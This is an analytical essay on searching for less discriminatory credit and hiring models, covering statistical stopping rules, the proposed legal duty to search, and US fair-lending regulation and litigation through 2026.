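In practice, some of the variation between models will be real. If the true AIRs also vary by about 0.02, the highest measured AIR among the 100 models will typically be about 0.82, and on average half of that model's apparent gain will be real. A lender therefore needs three sets of data: one to train the models, one to choose among them and one to test the chosen model. It shouldn't use the second set to report the improvement, because it picked the model for doing well on that set.

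Laufer and colleagues ran this kind of test on two public datasets. For each type of model they trained 10,000 versions, either by resampling the training data or by changing the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They then drew 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second dataset, and measured it on a third. They repeated this 2,000 times. One dataset, Adult, involves predicting who earns more than $50,000. The results for it, compared with the average candidate, were:

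| Model and search | Change in gap, percentage points | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 | −0.011 |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant. Utility rose for the random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and fell significantly for logistic regression. So even this crude search worked, sometimes without lowering utility, though it usually narrowed the gap only slightly.

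On the other dataset, German Credit, none of the reductions was significant. The dataset is much smaller, which made the results noisy, and the original gap was tiny, which left little to reduce. The chosen model was the least discriminatory of the 100 on new data between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, about as often as a random pick would be. Even for the random forests on Adult, it was the least discriminatory only 30% to 37% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often have tested and rejected a model that later proves fairer than the one it used.

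Held-out data may not exist once a dispute begins. The lender has used its old data to build the model, and the critic can see how recent applicants fared under it. Recent data are also incomplete, because loans take years to default and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Laufer and colleagues show that if accuracy is measured on the old data and disparity on the new, a rule that no lender could use can score perfectly on both. The rule approves everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone in the new data, so its accuracy is 100% on the first set and its disparity is zero on the second.

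That rule is obviously absurd, but a very flexible model can memorise its data similarly, and no clear line separates the two. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an LDA by its projected performance. A court or reviewer must be able to reasonably expect that the model will be at least as accurate as the original and have significantly less disparity. They think this requires judgment about matters such as the model's complexity. If a lender used a simple regression because it had little data, a critic's huge neural network might score better on every available measure and still do worse on future applicants.

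### When to stop

Since another model might always be better, a lender needs a way to decide when to stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem. The lender retrains the same kind of model with new random choices, keeps those that are accurate enough, and tracks the smallest gap in selection rates so far. It should stop when the expected reduction in that gap from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it.

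The lender doesn't know that expected reduction, but it can calculate an upper limit. After t models, with 95% confidence, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most:

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

The simplest version of the method then assumes the most favourable case for continuing, that any better model would eliminate the gap completely. If the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points, the limits are:

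| Models trained | Highest chance that the next is better | Highest expected reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.10 |

These limits hold for any distribution of the models' gaps, and the lender can check them after every model without weakening the guarantee. The lender could show the result to a court as evidence that further retraining was unlikely to help.

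Because the rule is so general, it is very cautious. Suppose a lender values each point of reduction at $10,000 and pays $1,000 to train and test a model. It should stop when the expected reduction falls below 0.1 points. With a best gap of 10 points, it would train almost 1,000 models and spend nearly $1 million, although eliminating the whole gap would be worth only $100,000. Hays and colleagues offer tighter limits for lenders willing to make assumptions. One assumption is that models become no more common as the gap gets smaller, which halves the expected reduction. The lender in this example would still train about 450 models.

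Hays and colleagues trained pools of 5,000 models on small samples from three public datasets, including one on mortgages. They treated each full dataset as the population so that they could calculate the true gain from continuing the search. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. In several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. The stopping rule generally stopped tens of models too late, and it did worse with logistic regression and with the mortgage data.

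The pools also give some support to the idea that fairer models need not be much less accurate. Disparity often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the least discriminatory model could lower accuracy by about five points. But each sample had only 3,000 records, and credit modelers often have hundreds of thousands or millions. Hays and colleagues expect larger samples to produce less variation between models, and so smaller gains from retraining.

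Their guarantee also covers only one way of generating models. A lender that has shown that new random seeds won't help may still find a less discriminatory model by changing its variables. And the guarantee requires each model to be an independent draw, so it doesn't apply to the evolutionary search that Schmidt's co-authors use, in which each generation depends on the results of the last. A lender using that search could stop when several generations in a row fail to raise the AIR by a worthwhile amount within its accuracy tolerance. That is weaker evidence than the guarantee provides, because the search may be stuck among similar models, so the lender should restart it from different random recipes before concluding that no better model can be found.

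## Whether the law should require a search

A lender can do all of this voluntarily. Schmidt's papers and slides from 2018 to 2022 don't address whether the law should require it to search. They present the search as a way to satisfy the existing legal test, in which the plaintiff has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

In May 2026 his companies, BLDS and SolasAI, went to court to defend that test, joining two nonprofits in suing the CFPB over the rule that removed disparate impact from its credit regulation. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the plaintiffs ask the court to strike down the rule, which would restore the old regulation but add nothing stricter. In a passage on the Alliance's work, they write that lenders have faced liability for "failure to search for and adopt" LDAs, but the similar passage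 on BLDS mentions only failure to adopt one. The plaintiffs may therefore believe that the law already required some searching, but neither the complaint nor Schmidt's earlier work settles whether he would want a statute that explicitly requires it.

The companies' financial interest is clearer. A plaintiff challenging a federal rule must show that the rule harms it, so the complaint describes lost business. Clients have cut their spending on both firms, others have paused contract talks with SolasAI, and SolasAI had to delay raising capital. A legal duty to search would presumably bring both firms more work than the old regulation did.

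### The argument for a duty

The main case for a legal duty to search comes from people who don't sell such searches. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that companies should have to search for LDAs and adopt them before using a model with a disparate impact in employment, housing or credit.

They start from the second step of the legal test, where an employer has to show "business necessity". The housing and credit regulations of the time also referred to necessity or need. In their view, a company doesn't need its model if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate LDA. They think one almost always exists because of model multiplicity, so a company that never looked has little basis for calling its model necessary.

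Requiring a search would move much of the work from the plaintiff to the defendant. Suppose a Black applicant sues a lender whose model rejected her. Under the usual approach, she would eventually have to find a less discriminatory alternative herself, without the lender's data or code.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a shorter version of the article, explains how the same case would go under the proposal. The lender would have to justify its measure of performance and show that it made a reasonable search, for example with records of the combinations of variables it tried. The applicant could reply that it skipped an easy and obvious step. If the lender had found an LDA and rejected it, it would have to explain why business necessity required the more discriminatory model. The third step would not change, so the applicant could still win by finding a model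 that a reasonable search had missed.

The Upstart monitorship shows how hard it is for an outsider to find less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs). The monitor had the company's cooperation and still took most of two years to identify viable LDAs, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend one. A plaintiff would have to do the same work while the lender resisted.

### Objections to the duty

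The main legal objection to requiring a search is that the plaintiff has to prove an alternative exists. The Supreme Court put that burden on the plaintiff in the third step of the disparate-impact test in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), and Congress kept it there in 1991.

Black, Koepke and colleagues reply that the history is more mixed. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative had less racial impact, and three other appeals courts had followed it by 1974. *Albemarle* did not expressly reject that approach. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies wrote that an employer validating a hiring test should make a reasonable search for alternatives. As late as 2006, an appeals court treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden.

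This history shows that courts could adopt the duty without a new statute, but not that they are likely to. No court had addressed the question when Black, Koepke and colleagues wrote. The federal housing department had also put the burden on plaintiffs in its 2013 rule, partly so that neither side would have to "prove a negative". That concern applies less to a duty to search, because a lender would only have to show what it tried, which is far easier than proving that no better model exists.

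A second objection is that the duty has no natural limit, because a lender can always train another model. Black, Koepke and colleagues would limit the search to what is reasonable. They would expect a company to make any investment that pays for itself, such as collecting data that improves accuracy enough to cover its cost. They would also expect it to follow practices that independent research has shown to work, to do more if the disparity is severe, and to record why it stopped. A large bank could probably manage under this standard. A small lender would have to guess what a judge might consider reasonable several years later, although a statistical stopping rule would at least give it a number to cite.

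They also argue that searching is cheap. Developers already train many models to find the most accurate one, and measuring disparity at the same time takes little extra computing. But staff must also estimate applicants' race, retest the candidate models and take a new model through internal review. If this work costs $100,000, it comes to $2 a loan for a bank that makes 50,000 loans a year and $200 a loan for a credit union that makes 500. A fair standard would have to require less of the credit union, and the proposal does include a company's resources among the relevant factors.

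The hardest problem is deciding how much accuracy a lender must give up. Black, Koepke and colleagues try to avoid it by requiring only "equally accurate" alternatives, but they count two models as equal if their performance differs by less than some threshold that depends on the context. Upstart and its monitor disagreed about how to set such a threshold. The monitor considered an alternative viable if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's. Upstart said that this "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The two sides never resolved the dispute, and a duty to search wouldn't have resolved it.

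Oddly, the monitor's method may also require a lender with less data to accept a larger loss in predictive performance. With 20,000 test loans, the 95% margin around an AUC of 0.78 is roughly plus or minus 0.018, so a model with an AUC of 0.77 counts as equivalent. With a million test loans, the margin is about 0.0025, and the same model would not. A regulator could avoid this by setting a fixed tolerance, and some people who do this work for lenders say they would welcome one.

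### How lenders search in practice

That last finding comes from *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), for which Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Four of the six researchers had also proposed the duty to search.

Every participant at a regulated institution described a team responsible for fair lending, but the teams' searches varied widely. Most participants said they mainly removed one variable at a time and retrained the model, a method that BLDS and its partners had criticised in their 2020 white paper. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. One engineer, whose firm had used generative adversarial networks, found them "way more impactful" than removing variables. Schmidt had warned in co-authored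 papers that regulators were unlikely to accept a related technique, adversarial de-biasing. One lawyer's bank often didn't test models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident that it could defend them as common practice.

Some of the obstacles were organisational. Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models, to avoid any suggestion of disparate treatment. One engineer said the fair lending team would tell modelers to change a model but wouldn't let them see the disparity analysis, so they didn't know what to change. Another institution gave modelers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, because its lawyer worried that running it 150 times would be a "backhanded way" of getting at the demographic data. For that team, the limit rules out most of the automated searches that Schmidt's co-authors recommend.

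Participants said that regulators' examinations prompted this work more than lawsuits did. Financial regulators can inspect a lender's models routinely, without waiting for a complaint. The same lawyer said that the institution searched for LDAs "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than because of litigation risk. If that is typical, a duty to search that was enforced only in court might change little. Black, Koepke and colleagues also suggested writing the duty into regulators' examination manuals, which looks more promising on this evidence.

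A lender that found an LDA might not use it. Fair lending staff give advice, but business managers decide whether to follow it and how much performance they are willing to lose. One engineer said that an executive could decide, within company policy, that an LDA wasn't worth adopting, and could keep the original model and accept its legal risk. Some companies tolerated no loss of performance. A vendor had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful, which is a thousandth of the 0.001 in Schmidt's example.

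Another vendor asked why a lender would let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it but not accept a similar loss to reduce disparity. A lender could answer that it doesn't choose the decline and that the two losses would add up. Still, the lender set its retraining threshold for other reasons, so the threshold is a useful check on any claim that a much smaller loss is unacceptable.

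Interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and of the reasons people give for them. They can't show how common each practice is, especially since Black, Bogen and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and spoke to nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators. They also can't show how much disparity each kind of search removed. Participants may have made their employers sound more diligent than they are, although many complained freely. Because these lenders faced examinations and lawsuits at the same time, their accounts can't establish what they would do if the examinations stopped.

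### Federal credit law since 2025

The CFPB no longer examines lenders for disparate impact in credit. Under the previous administration, it had described rigorous searches for less discriminatory alternatives, in remarks, as "a critical component of fair lending compliance management". Lenders took the expectation seriously, but the government could drop it quickly because it rested on remarks and examinations, not on a regulation that required a search.

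In April 2025 the CFPB announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistics. Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, then directed all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Venable reports that by spring 2026 the CFPB had dropped disparate impact from supervision and enforcement.

The CFPB then changed the regulation itself. It proposed the new rule in November 2025, received about 64,000 comments in the 32 days allowed, and published the final version unchanged on April 22, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), the regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. A neutral criterion can still be unlawful if a lender intentionally uses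 it as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

However, an agency can't repeal a statute. The Supreme Court has never ruled on disparate impact claims under the Act, but lower courts have allowed them, so a rejected applicant can still sue and ask a court to follow those decisions. The lender would have a new defence, because the Act protects companies that rely in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Mortgage lenders have less to gain from the change, because the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

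The suit by BLDS, SolasAI and the nonprofits is before a federal court in Washington. The plaintiffs didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, and the rule took effect on schedule. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

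The central dispute is whether the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics covers only intentional discrimination. The CFPB argues that it does, because the Act lacks the references to effects found in other statutes. The plaintiffs in Washington reply that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs*, and that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The phrase in *Griggs* comes from the Court's opinion and not from Title VII, which weakens the comparison. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the lower courts to side with the plaintiffs and the Supreme Court to be much less receptive.

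The CFPB also argues that disparate-impact liability raises constitutional concerns because it encourages lenders to balance outcomes by race. In the complaint, the plaintiffs say the CFPB gave no example of such balancing from five decades of enforcement. They point instead to changes lenders have made in how they treat non-taxable income and criminal records, neither of which involves balancing by race. The constitutional argument could be a bigger problem for a duty to search. Black, Koepke and colleagues defend their proposal partly by arguing that the Equal Protection Clause doesn't apply directly to private companies, but it does apply to a government that orders companies to search.

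Parts of the industry also had doubts about the rule. According to the complaint, comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce reflect a fear that lenders will stop voluntarily looking for disparities because the CFPB might treat the effort as disparate treatment. The Innovation Council, whose members include Upstart, credited disparate-impact liability with providing a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination". So a company can reject a particular LDA, as Upstart did, and still prefer to keep disparate-impact liability.

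### Employers, insurers and the states

Employers face a more secure disparate impact law than lenders do, but have had less day-to-day pressure to search. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so no agency can remove it by changing a regulation. But the EEOC has never routinely examined employers' hiring models the way bank regulators examined credit models. It depends almost entirely on complaints from workers, who rarely know how a model scored them, and the executive order directs it to give disparate impact cases low priority. Workers can still sue on their own once the EEOC issues them a right-to-sue notice.

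Some local and state rules partly fill the gap. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary of the results, but not to look for a fairer tool if the audit finds a disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues criticise audit proposals in general for this omission and present a duty to search as the next step. Illinois went further with a law, effective in January 2026, that prohibits employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

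Insurers have faced the least federal pressure, because insurance is regulated mainly by the states. One participant in the interviews had not seen insurers regularly test for bias or reduce it, and said that they "have to be required to do it". Colorado passed such a requirement in 2021, covering insurers' use of outside consumer data and of algorithms that rely on it. Under the law, a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group counts as unfair if it goes beyond what the insurer's losses and costs reasonably explain. This standard is closer to the second step of the disparate impact test than to the third, because an insurer could satisfy it by showing that the disparity matches the risk, without checking whether another model would predict as well with a smaller disparity.

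Many states still recognise disparate impact in credit, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders not to abandon the analysis. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million over allegations that included failing to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. The executive order directs the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides such state rules. Until a court decides that it does, a lender that uses one model nationwide has to build it to meet the rules of the strictest state where it lends.
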